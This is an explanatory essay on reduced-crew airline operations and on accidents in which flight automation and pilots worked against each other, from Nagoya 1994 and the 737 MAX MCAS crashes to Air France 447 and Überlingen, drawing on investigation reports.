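The European regulator, EASA, commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study whether either of two proposals for reducing airline crews could be as safe as flying with two pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot is alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

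*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers the first proposal. The project drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to examine fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to examine how a single pilot handles normal flight and failures.

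Much of the risk lies in handing over control. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, with 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The proposed periods of single-pilot flight would last 120 to 150 minutes. At 480 knots, an airliner covers about 1,000 nautical miles in that time, so the resting pilot may wake to different weather and different diversion airports. Earlier research found that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes.

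If something fails while one pilot is asleep, the other has to deal with it and also explain the situation to a colleague who has just woken up. In the A320 experiment, crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. The researchers had not given them a procedure for briefing the woken pilot, so a good procedure might solve part of the problem. The experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on the crews' performance, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one.

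In the experiments on failures, most participants found it hard to follow the rule that a woken pilot must wait before taking part. Several called a fixed recovery time artificial, and the rule seemed especially unrealistic when the woken pilot was the captain. The captain has final authority over the flight but would have to stay out of the first part of an emergency while a junior colleague handled it.

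The manufacturers did not share details of the systems they were developing to support these handovers, so Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how much the systems would help.

For flights with only one pilot, the most obvious danger is that the pilot becomes incapacitated. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. The second pilot is the simplest explanation for the airlines' record, although charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways.

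Partial incapacitation is probably much more common. The 4,161 pilots who answered this part of the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or roughly once in every 60 eight-hour flights. The survey did not define the term, so the figure probably includes pilots who were just very tired, but it leaves out cases that colleagues failed to notice.

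If a pilot flying alone became incapacitated, an automated system would have to detect it. The researchers found that wearable sensors and cameras that monitor the pilot's face and posture do not yet perform well enough, and European data protection law restricts the use of the personal data they collect. The system could instead check whether the pilot makes the expected control inputs, perhaps with a button the pilot must press from time to time, like the dead man's switch on a train.

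That method takes time, as it does in Garmin's Emergency Autoland. The delay may be acceptable in the cruise, but the report concludes that close to the ground the aircraft would need almost instant detection, some form of envelope protection during take-off and landing, or both. Faster detection leaves less time to collect evidence, so the system would also be more likely to take control from a healthy pilot who is sitting still.

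Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for single-pilot flights. This means nobody has shown single-pilot airliners to be safe enough, which is a weaker finding than that they are dangerous. The agency has left open the possibility of a "smart cockpit" that reduces the pilot's workload, monitors alertness and detects incapacitation.

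EASA wants to see this technology improve safety on normal flights with two pilots before it considers smaller crews. Over thousands of ordinary flight hours, airlines could also collect data that simulator experiments lack by counting how often the monitor wrongly judges a healthy pilot to be incapacitated, while a second pilot is there to correct it.

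## Accidents and incidents in which automation worked against the crew

Crews on several real flights have had to counteract their aircraft's automation with lives at stake, unlike the drivers and pilots in the simulators.

### Pushing against the autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300-600 by hand towards the runway at Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch below the thrust levers. It selects go-around mode, which pilots use to break off a landing and climb away. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives the times of what followed, counted here from the moment he triggered the lever:

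- **7 seconds:** The captain, who had noticed the mistake, told him to "disengage it".
- **13 seconds:** One of the pilots engaged both autopilots, probably to get back to the normal approach path. Go-around mode was still on, so the autopilots began to raise the nose.
- **13 to 31 seconds:** The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to keep descending. The autopilots moved the horizontal stabiliser the other way, almost to its nose-up limit.
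- **44 seconds:** The first officer disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was.
- **52 seconds:** The angle of attack reached the alpha floor threshold, and the engines automatically increased thrust. This pushed the nose up further.
- **58 seconds:** The captain took over. He pushed the wheel fully forward, then gave up on landing and applied full thrust.
- **100 seconds:** The aircraft, which had pitched up to more than 52 degrees and stalled, hit the ground. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

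The investigators found no malfunction that contributed to the accident. The autopilots were flying a go-around while the first officer was trying to continue the approach. When he pushed the control column, he moved only the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. The autopilots moved the whole stabiliser, which has about three times the area of the elevators, so their input gradually outweighed his.

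The crew could have disconnected the autopilots at any time with a button. A push of 15 kilograms would also have disconnected them in most other modes, but not in go-around mode. The pilots may have thought they could safely overpower the autopilots because the A300 let them help the autopilot by hand while it was capturing the approach path. The flight manual described pushing against the autopilot as a protection if it misbehaved, but warned pilots not to do so when it was working normally. A pilot who wasn't sure whether it was working normally would have had trouble following both instructions.

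Go-around mode was also hard to leave. The captain twice reminded the first officer that it was still on, and the crew apparently tried to cancel it by pressing the landing mode button, which had no effect until they had selected other vertical and lateral modes.

The only signs that the stabiliser was moving were two indicators and a pair of turning wheels beside the pilots in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally designed an alarm for this. The British regulator wanted it to sound less often during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by disabling it whenever the autopilot was on, which left this crew without a warning they needed.

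Pilots opposing the autopilot had put aircraft into the same state in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard on the control column in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", so China Airlines decided to install it only when its flight control computers needed repair. None needed repair before the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission records that France made the modification mandatory in August 1994 and that the FAA gave American operators 60 days to install it.

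The commission also blamed the crew for misunderstanding the automation and the captain for taking over too late. But it thought training was of limited help with functions that pilots rarely use. It asked France and Airbus to review the design, taking into account how people behave under stress.

### Braking devices locked out at Warsaw

The Airbus A320's systems detect a landing from the load on the wheels and how fast they are turning. When Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, the spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to reduce its lift, could extend only if each main landing gear leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required the load on both legs. Such locks are meant to prevent deployment in flight. In 1991, a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and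 all 223 people on board died.

According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the crew added about 20 knots to the approach speed because other pilots had reported wind shear, and banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left landing gear took no load for another nine seconds, during which the aircraft travelled a further 755 metres.

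During those nine seconds, the pilot pressed the brakes, found they did not work, and asked his colleague for help. The spoilers and thrust reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes started working only about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft left the wet runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing one pilot and one passenger.

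The lock was only one reason the aircraft failed to stop. A rough calculation suggests that, at the average deceleration it later achieved, the aircraft would have needed about 1,830 metres to stop from its speed at first touchdown. It had 2,030 metres left, so even with an override the crew would have had almost no margin, with about two seconds for the spoilers and reversers to take effect. The commission mainly blamed the crew, who landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit and could still have gone around after touching down.

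The computers correctly registered that the left leg had not taken the aircraft's weight, but the designers had made most of the braking depend on that leg bearing weight and had given the crew no alternative. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency control for the spoilers and reversers. Such a control would have helped here, but it would also have let a pilot deploy them in the air by mistake.

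### False angles of attack on two Airbuses

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes, for many measurements. The ATSB reports that two minutes later the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. They did this to protect it from a stall, although it was not stalling.

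The computers had a filter for bad data. When one sensor's reading suddenly differed from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the current reading. A single short spike was over by then, but a second spike arriving just as the 1.2 seconds ended got through. Flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that the algorithm was "generally very effective" but could not handle spikes with this spacing.

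The captain pulled back on the stick, at first with no apparent effect. The false command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers were hurt. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The crew were also getting false stall and overspeed warnings. They could in principle have switched off the faulty unit, but nobody could have identified it before the first pitch-down.

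Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that failed in this way, and later redesigned the filter. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the fault had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The investigators never identified what triggered the spikes, but they found two other flights on which a unit had failed in the same way without upsetting the aircraft.

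In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors stuck on a Lufthansa A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the first stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after departure, and the second at 4.6 degrees a minute later. Because the two readings were close enough to agree, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working.

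The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, describes how the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display near 31,000 feet and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend and lost 4,000 feet in the roughly one minute it took the crew to stop it. For some time after that, they had to keep pulling back on the stick to stay level because the angle-of-attack protection was still commanding the nose down.

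The crew contacted Lufthansa's maintenance staff, who first suggested switching off the third air data unit. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that this had no effect. The third unit was connected to the only good sensor, whose readings the computers had presumably already rejected. Twelve minutes later, after looking at the aircraft's data, the maintenance staff wrote that the first two sensors seemed to be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit, the aircraft dropped into alternate law, and the nose-down command stopped. BFU (2015), SKYbrary's summary of the interim report, states that the crew had to switch off two units. The crew landed safely in Munich.

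This crew had time and someone on the ground who could read the data. The following month, regulators introduced an emergency procedure that crews can follow without either, by switching off two air data units at the first symptoms.

### How MCAS worked

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At high angles of attack, their casings produce lift that pushes the nose up. This would make the control column easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, when certification rules require it to become harder to pull. Boeing therefore added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

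In the original version, it worked like this:

1. MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold.
2. It turned the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speeds, it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds.
3. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped, and the pilot could move the stabiliser back.
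4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the measured angle was still too high.

MCAS's repeated activation made sense if the aircraft was close to a stall, because the angle of attack would fall as the nose came down. With a faulty sensor, the measured angle never fell, so MCAS could keep activating indefinitely. With the flaps up, the pilots' electric trim moved the stabiliser at about 0.2 degrees per second. Undoing a full nine-second activation therefore took about 12 seconds, and the next one could begin five seconds later.

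The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight and did not compare the two. It therefore lacked the basic protection against a single fault that an Airbus gets from its three sensors. Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees, and only in manoeuvres with a high load factor. It later extended the system to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the load-factor condition, which left the angle of attack as the main trigger.

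Boeing accepted the single sensor because it assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation within a few seconds and correct it. The tests behind this assumption simulated the movement of the stabiliser, but not the false alarms that a bad sensor would also cause. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

A pilot could respond to MCAS in three ways. The natural response was to pull back on the column. On earlier 737s, this stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had disabled that function for MCAS because the system was supposed to work while a pilot was pulling. Using the electric trim switches stopped MCAS only temporarily. Two cut-out switches between the pilots stopped it for good by disconnecting the motor that moves the stabiliser.

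On the previous generation of 737s, one of the cut-out switches disconnected only the automatic trim, so pilots could still use the electric trim switches on the control wheel. On the MAX, either cut-out switch disconnected both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim, so a pilot who turned off MCAS had to move the stabiliser with a hand-cranked wheel.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) attributes the error to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated and mechanics had fitted the day before.

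The captain's stick shaker began warning of a stall as the aircraft took off, and the crew had conflicting speed and altitude readings. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. Extending the flaps again stopped MCAS, but the crew had no way of knowing why. A few minutes later, they retracted the flaps a second time, and MCAS resumed.

For about six minutes, the captain used the electric trim to bring the nose back up each time MCAS pushed it down, more than 20 times in all. He was overriding MCAS without knowing that it existed, while the first officer searched the emergency checklists for a procedure that matched their problem. The captain then handed him control. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter than the captain's, so the stabiliser moved further nose-down with each activation. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing everyone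 on board.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before. They used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on to see whether the fault had gone, and cut it off again when it hadn't. They then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, so they had a third person to help diagnose the problem.

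That flight shows that pilots could overcome a false activation without being told about MCAS, though this crew needed help from another person in the cockpit. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* notes that the crew's incomplete entry in the defect log left the fault unrepaired. The next crew therefore had to diagnose the problem from scratch.

Boeing and the FAA responded in November 2018 by telling pilots to treat these symptoms as a runaway stabiliser. Pilots were to reduce the load on the column with the electric trim, then use the cut-out switches.

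### Ethiopian 302 and the trim wheel

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Just after take-off, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right stayed near 15, and the captain's stick shaker started and ran continuously.

After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. The captain pulled back on the control column and briefly used the electric trim, which reversed only a small part of the movement. MCAS activated again, and this time he trimmed for longer. About 35 seconds after the first activation began, the first officer suggested the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed. The next MCAS command had no effect.

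The crew had found the right switches, but the stabiliser was still well nose-down, and the captain had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay in the air. He asked the first officer to use the trim wheel, but the first officer said it wasn't working.

The wheel turns a long screw that raises or lowers the front edge of the stabiliser. To bring the nose up, that edge has to go down. But the captain was holding the elevators up to compensate for the bad trim, and the air pressing down on them forced the stabiliser's front edge up against the screw. The faster the aircraft flew, the harder the wheel was to turn, because air loads grow with the square of the speed. At 340 knots, the 737's maximum operating speed, these loads are about 2.4 times as large as at 220 knots. The crew had left the engines at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying faster than 340 knots.

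Pilots of early 737s learned a technique for trimming by hand when the load on the stabilizer's jackscrew made the trim wheel hard to turn. They relaxed their pull on the column for a few seconds to unload the screw, cranked the wheel while the nose dropped, then pulled up and repeated. This requires altitude, so a pilot close to the ground has good reason not to ease the pull.

The recorded data suggest that the crew eventually switched the electric trim back on. The captain made two brief nose-up inputs, which were much too short to correct the trim. MCAS activated for the last time five seconds after these inputs, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later.

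### The dispute over the crew's part

The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, published in December 2022. They argued that manufacturers assume a crew can quickly diagnose an abnormal situation, but that a very unusual one can cause "a total loss of understanding" (quoted in Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*). They thought the stick shaker and the contradictory instruments disrupted the pilots' teamwork from the start.

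American and French investigators accepted that MCAS had contributed to the crash but objected that Ethiopia's report neglected the crew's role. Ethiopia had not included their comments in the report, so both agencies published them separately, a step the NTSB (2022) called unusual. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB held that the crew's poor management of the flight and the airline's poor preparation were also causes.

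The French agency, the BEA, was more specific, writing that the crew's "inadequate actions" had played a part, particularly before MCAS first activated, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Both agencies also suggested that Ethiopian Airlines had not properly trained its pilots in the instructions Boeing issued after the Lion Air crash. John Lauber, the former Airbus safety executive who had defended hard limits, told the same outlet that ignoring other factors meant missing important lessons.

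The NTSB (2023) thought that something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor's vane, while the Ethiopian report blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture.

National interest may have influenced each side. Ethiopia was investigating its own state-owned airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. But much of what the two sides said about the crew is compatible with the account of the trim wheel. If the pilots had reduced thrust in the first minute, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires, the wheel would have been easier to turn later. Their failure to do so made the accident more likely, but they were dealing with a false stall warning caused by the faulty sensor, and a pilot who thinks the aircraft may be about to stall is naturally reluctant to reduce thrust.

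The investigation of Lion Air 610 caused less dispute. The Indonesian report spread responsibility among the design, the maintenance and the crew, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS in several ways.

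MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. With only two sensors, the computers cannot identify the faulty one, but pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

The comparison will not detect a failure that affects both sensors in the same way, so Boeing also limited what MCAS can do. It now activates only once each time the measured angle rises too high, and it can never move the stabiliser too far for a pilot to hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Such a failure could still cause MCAS to push the nose down, but the pilot's natural response of pulling back would now be enough to keep control.

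Boeing also added an alert on every aircraft for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. On the first MAX aircraft, this alert had worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Pilots must now see MCAS work in a simulator and practise dealing with a runaway stabiliser and a false angle-of-attack reading. The European and Canadian regulators let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, which removes one of the distractions both crews had faced. EASA, the European regulator, also asked Boeing for a third source of angle-of-attack data.

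### The JetBlue pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the board's records, lists 22 people with minor injuries and 102 unhurt. According to the BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds, and the autopilot then corrected it.

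AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reproduces JetBlue's report to the FAA, in which the airline identified a fault in one of the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The sensors do not seem to have been the problem in this case. The autopilot stayed on throughout. The crew diverted to Tampa, where mechanics replaced the computer.

Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might have corrupted the computer's data. At the end of November, EASA issued an emergency directive that barred the affected computers from flight until airlines had replaced them with serviceable ones. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that the directive covered the A319, A320 and A321. About 6,000 aircraft needed work, 545 of them in the United States. Most only had to go back to the software version before L104, so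 airlines fixed nearly all of them within days.

The cause remains in dispute. Passengers have sued JetBlue and Airbus. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the BEA's notice mentions a switchover between the two ELACs, not solar radiation. They also allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers. The two explanations are compatible, because corrupted data in one computer could have caused the other to take over. The notice is weak evidence against Airbus's explanation, because the BEA relied on what the American authorities had told it. The factual report in the NTSB record does not settle the cause.

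An override would not have helped the JetBlue crew much, because the automation corrected the pitch-down before they could have identified the faulty computer.

### Overrides that required a diagnosis

| Flight | What went wrong in the automation | What would have stopped it | What the crew had to work out | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 140 | Autopilots engaged in the wrong mode | Disconnecting them and retrimming | That the autopilots were moving the stabiliser | About a minute |
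| Lufthansa 2904 | Braking devices locked until both legs carried weight | Nothing once on the runway, except going around | That the left leg was not yet loaded | 9 seconds |
| Qantas 72 | Filter let through false spikes | Switching off one air data unit | Which unit was faulty | Under 2 seconds for the first pitch-down |
| Lufthansa A321 | Two frozen sensors outvoted a good one | Switching off air data units | That the sensors in agreement were wrong | Over 12 minutes, after an initial descent of a minute |
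| Lion Air 610 | MCAS used one false sensor | Cut-out switches | That the stabiliser was running away | About 6 minutes of repeated activations |
| Ethiopian 302 | MCAS used one false sensor | Trimming back, then cut-out switches | The same, and that the order mattered | About 35 seconds until the crew used the switches |
| JetBlue 1230 | Fault in a flight control computer | Nothing the crew could do in time | Not applicable | 4 to 5 seconds |

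On most of these flights, the pilots nominally had final authority because they could override the automation. Pilots push or pull on the controls when an aircraft pitches the wrong way, but on the A300, the A321 and the 737 MAX that was not enough. They needed to use a switch elsewhere in the cockpit, and to choose the right one they first had to know which system was at fault. Alarms set off by bad sensors made the fault harder to identify.

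The crews that worked out the problem had help, the A321 pilots from maintenance staff who were reading their data, and the Lion Air crew on the evening before the crash from a third pilot. Neither case is therefore a straightforward success to count when estimating how often a two-person crew would succeed alone.

Successes are also hard to count because accident reports seldom cover flights on which a crew dealt with the same fault. Investigators examined the earlier Lion Air flight closely only because the next one crashed. In the Qantas case, investigators looked for other failures of the air data unit only after one had injured more than a hundred people. The rate of one pitch-down in 28 million hours is unusual because the number of flight hours is known, but it covers only one fault. The cases in the table therefore show ways an override can fail, but they can't be used to estimate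 how often this happens.

The changes made to the A300 and the 737 MAX both let a pilot overcome the automation by pushing or pulling on the control column, without diagnosing the problem. A hard push now disconnects the A300's autopilot, which is safe because a pilot can fly without one. If pulling on the column had switched off MCAS on the 737 MAX, MCAS would have been useless in a real approach to a stall, when the pilot is pulling too hard. Boeing instead left MCAS on and limited its strength. This keeps some of the protection against a pilot's mistake and lets the pilot survive if MCAS activates wrongly. The approach only works where a weaker intervention is still strong enough to be useful.

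## Accidents in which the crew erred or protection was absent, overridden or at its limit

Automation that acts on bad data can crash an aircraft, and so can a pilot whose commands nothing limits. On some flights, the main cause of the accident was the crew's commands or their failure to give any. These accidents raise the question of whether automation with more authority would have prevented them.

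### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), no speed display was wrong for more than about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first false readings, killing all 228 people on board.

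The flight control computers switch to alternate law if no two of their three airspeeds agree, or if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second, which suggests that several probes have iced up together. The second check worked as intended on Air France 447, and the switch removed the aircraft's stall protection. That protection limits the angle of attack, and the limit varies with the Mach number, so the computers cannot set it without a reliable airspeed.

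The same false readings disconnected the autopilot and, a few seconds later, the autothrust. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had never practised. They also had to read a series of failure messages, none of which identified the disagreement between airspeeds. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The crew lost the protection just as their workload peaked, because the limits, the autopilot and the autothrust all depended on the same airspeed measurements.

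The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute while losing speed. At about 37,500 feet, a stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, or shared a common belief that an Airbus cannot stall, which is true only in normal law. In the BEA's simulation, an aircraft with no stick input rolled slowly to the left but barely changed pitch or altitude.

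The stall warning later became misleading because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings below 60 knots as invalid and silenced it. In the deep stall, lowering the nose therefore brought the warning back, and at least twice the pilot responded by pulling up.

Normal law would have stopped the pilot from stalling the aircraft, and the data it needed may have become available again in time. According to the BEA's reconstruction, two of the three airspeeds were valid and in agreement again at least five seconds before the long stall warning began. But after a fault like this, the computers usually stay in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

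### AirAsia 8501

An AirAsia A320 crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014 with 162 people on board. DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015) traces the first fault to a cracked solder joint in the system that limits the rudder's travel. The system had already failed 23 times, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*.

A rudder control fault set off four alerts on the AirAsia aircraft's last flight. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports that someone then reset the circuit breaker of a computer that manages the rudder. The power interruption disconnected the autopilot and autothrust, and the aircraft went into alternate law. The crew's handbook, which the Indonesian agency KNKT reproduces, warned pilots not to reset more than one computer at once unless instructed to.

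On AirAsia flight QZ8501, the rudder moved two degrees to the left, and nobody touched the stick for nine seconds while the aircraft rolled. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that the bank reached 54 degrees. The captain gave the ambiguous order "pull down", and the first officer pulled back. The captain moved his own stick too, but an Airbus adds the two pilots' inputs together unless one of them presses a button to take priority. The aircraft climbed, stalled and did not recover.

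In normal law, the computers would have countered the roll without pilot input and prevented the stall. Unlike the Air France crew, these pilots seem to have removed the protection themselves by cutting power to a computer. Designers could make that impossible in flight, but the crew of the Lufthansa A321 with frozen sensors survived because they could switch equipment off. Repairing the solder joint would have been simpler than changing the design. KNKT records that neither pilot had practised recovering from an upset in an A320 simulator.

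### Pulling against the stick pusher

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, with its autopilot on. The crew reduced power and lowered the landing gear, and the airspeed fell by 50 knots in 21 seconds. At 131 knots, the stick shaker warned of a stall and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled the nose up to 19 degrees. The aircraft stalled and rolled violently. The stick pusher activated three times to lower the nose, and the captain pulled against it each time. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

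*Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the NTSB's official account of the accident, concludes that the captain caused the stall by pulling back in response to the stick shaker. The aircraft was not about to stall when the warning began, because the crew had set a switch for icy conditions that made the warning come 20 knots early. At the rate the aircraft was slowing, this gave them about eight extra seconds.

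Pulling up can be the right response to a stalled tailplane, but *DH8D, vicinity Buffalo NY USA, 2009*, a summary of the findings, considers it unlikely that the captain was trying to recover from one. He did not recognise that the stick pusher was responding correctly. FlightGlobal notes that the pusher's designers deliberately made it weak enough for a pilot to overpower.

This accident is good evidence for hard limits, because the aircraft was sound and the pilot was plainly wrong. But a stronger pusher might have acted too late, since the NTSB lists the stall and the extreme roll before the pusher's first activation. A limit like the one in Airbus's normal law would have acted earlier, by blocking the pilot's first pull. Automatic thrust might have made that limit unnecessary without taking any command away from the pilot.

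### Habsheim and the Hudson

At an air show at Habsheim in eastern France on 26 June 1988, an Air France A320 carrying 136 people flew along the runway at about 30 feet with its engines at idle. It slowed until its angle of attack was close to the maximum, then hit the trees beyond the runway. Three passengers died.

The official investigators blamed the crew for flying too low and too slowly with the engines at idle, and for adding power too late. The captain, Michel Asseline, maintained that the engines were slow to respond and that the aircraft did not pitch up when he pulled back. Code7700, a website for pilots, cautions that he gave many interviews to a television series that told the story sympathetically.

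His supporters can point to one real anomaly, which is that the aircraft reached only about 15 degrees although the computers' limit was 17.5. He may therefore have been right that the aircraft held back some of what he asked for, which could have happened without any malfunction. The extra degrees might still not have carried it over the trees, because an aircraft that slow has little speed to trade for height and idling engines take several seconds to reach full thrust. Alpha floor could not supply the thrust sooner, because it does not work so close to the ground.

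The same gap between the limit and the response appeared in the US Airways A320 that ditched in the Hudson River on 15 January 2009, the subject of the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). With no thrust, the captain had one chance to raise the nose and soften the impact. The investigators' performance study, quoted in the pilots' forum discussion *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, records that for the last two seconds the captain's stick was fully back and the angle of attack was still below its maximum.

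Below 100 feet, part of the control law weakened the aircraft's response to the captain's increasingly large pulls. This part damps the phugoid, a slow cycle in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. The aircraft hit the water descending at 750 feet per minute, and the impact damaged the rear fuselage and let water in. All 155 people on board survived.

One pilot on the forum objects that phugoid damping is useless a few feet above the surface, because the aircraft will touch down before a phugoid cycle can develop. That seems right, and it makes the Hudson landing an argument for giving the automation slightly less authority. But the stall protection as a whole probably helped, because the captain could pull the stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft. The NTSB recommended teaching Airbus pilots that the protection can affect the aircraft's pitch response.

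### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Their TCAS units issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) recounts that, at almost the same moment, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend.

The cockpit recording in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) shows the Tupolev's crew weighing the two commands. One pilot remarked, "It says 'climb'", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They descended, and so did the Boeing. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued the Tupolev's crew a command to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

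TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite commands, so the result can be worse if only one crew obeys than if neither does. If the Boeing had ignored its command and stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev's path had been unchanged, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If autopilots had flown both commands, the aircraft would have moved apart.

The crew had no clear rule about which instruction to follow. The BFU, as FlightGlobal quotes it, held that TCAS "provides only one procedure", which is to follow its command. But the international regulations were ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The accident is therefore stronger evidence for a clear order of precedence than for taking the controls away from pilots. International rules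 now require crews to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise.

### Helios 522

On 14 August 2005, Helios flight 522, a Boeing 737, left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens with its pressurisation system in manual mode, and the cabin did not pressurise as the plane climbed. Nobody on board overruled the automation. FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* lists the official direct causes: the pilots missed the switch setting on three checklists, failed to identify the warnings and then passed out from lack of oxygen.

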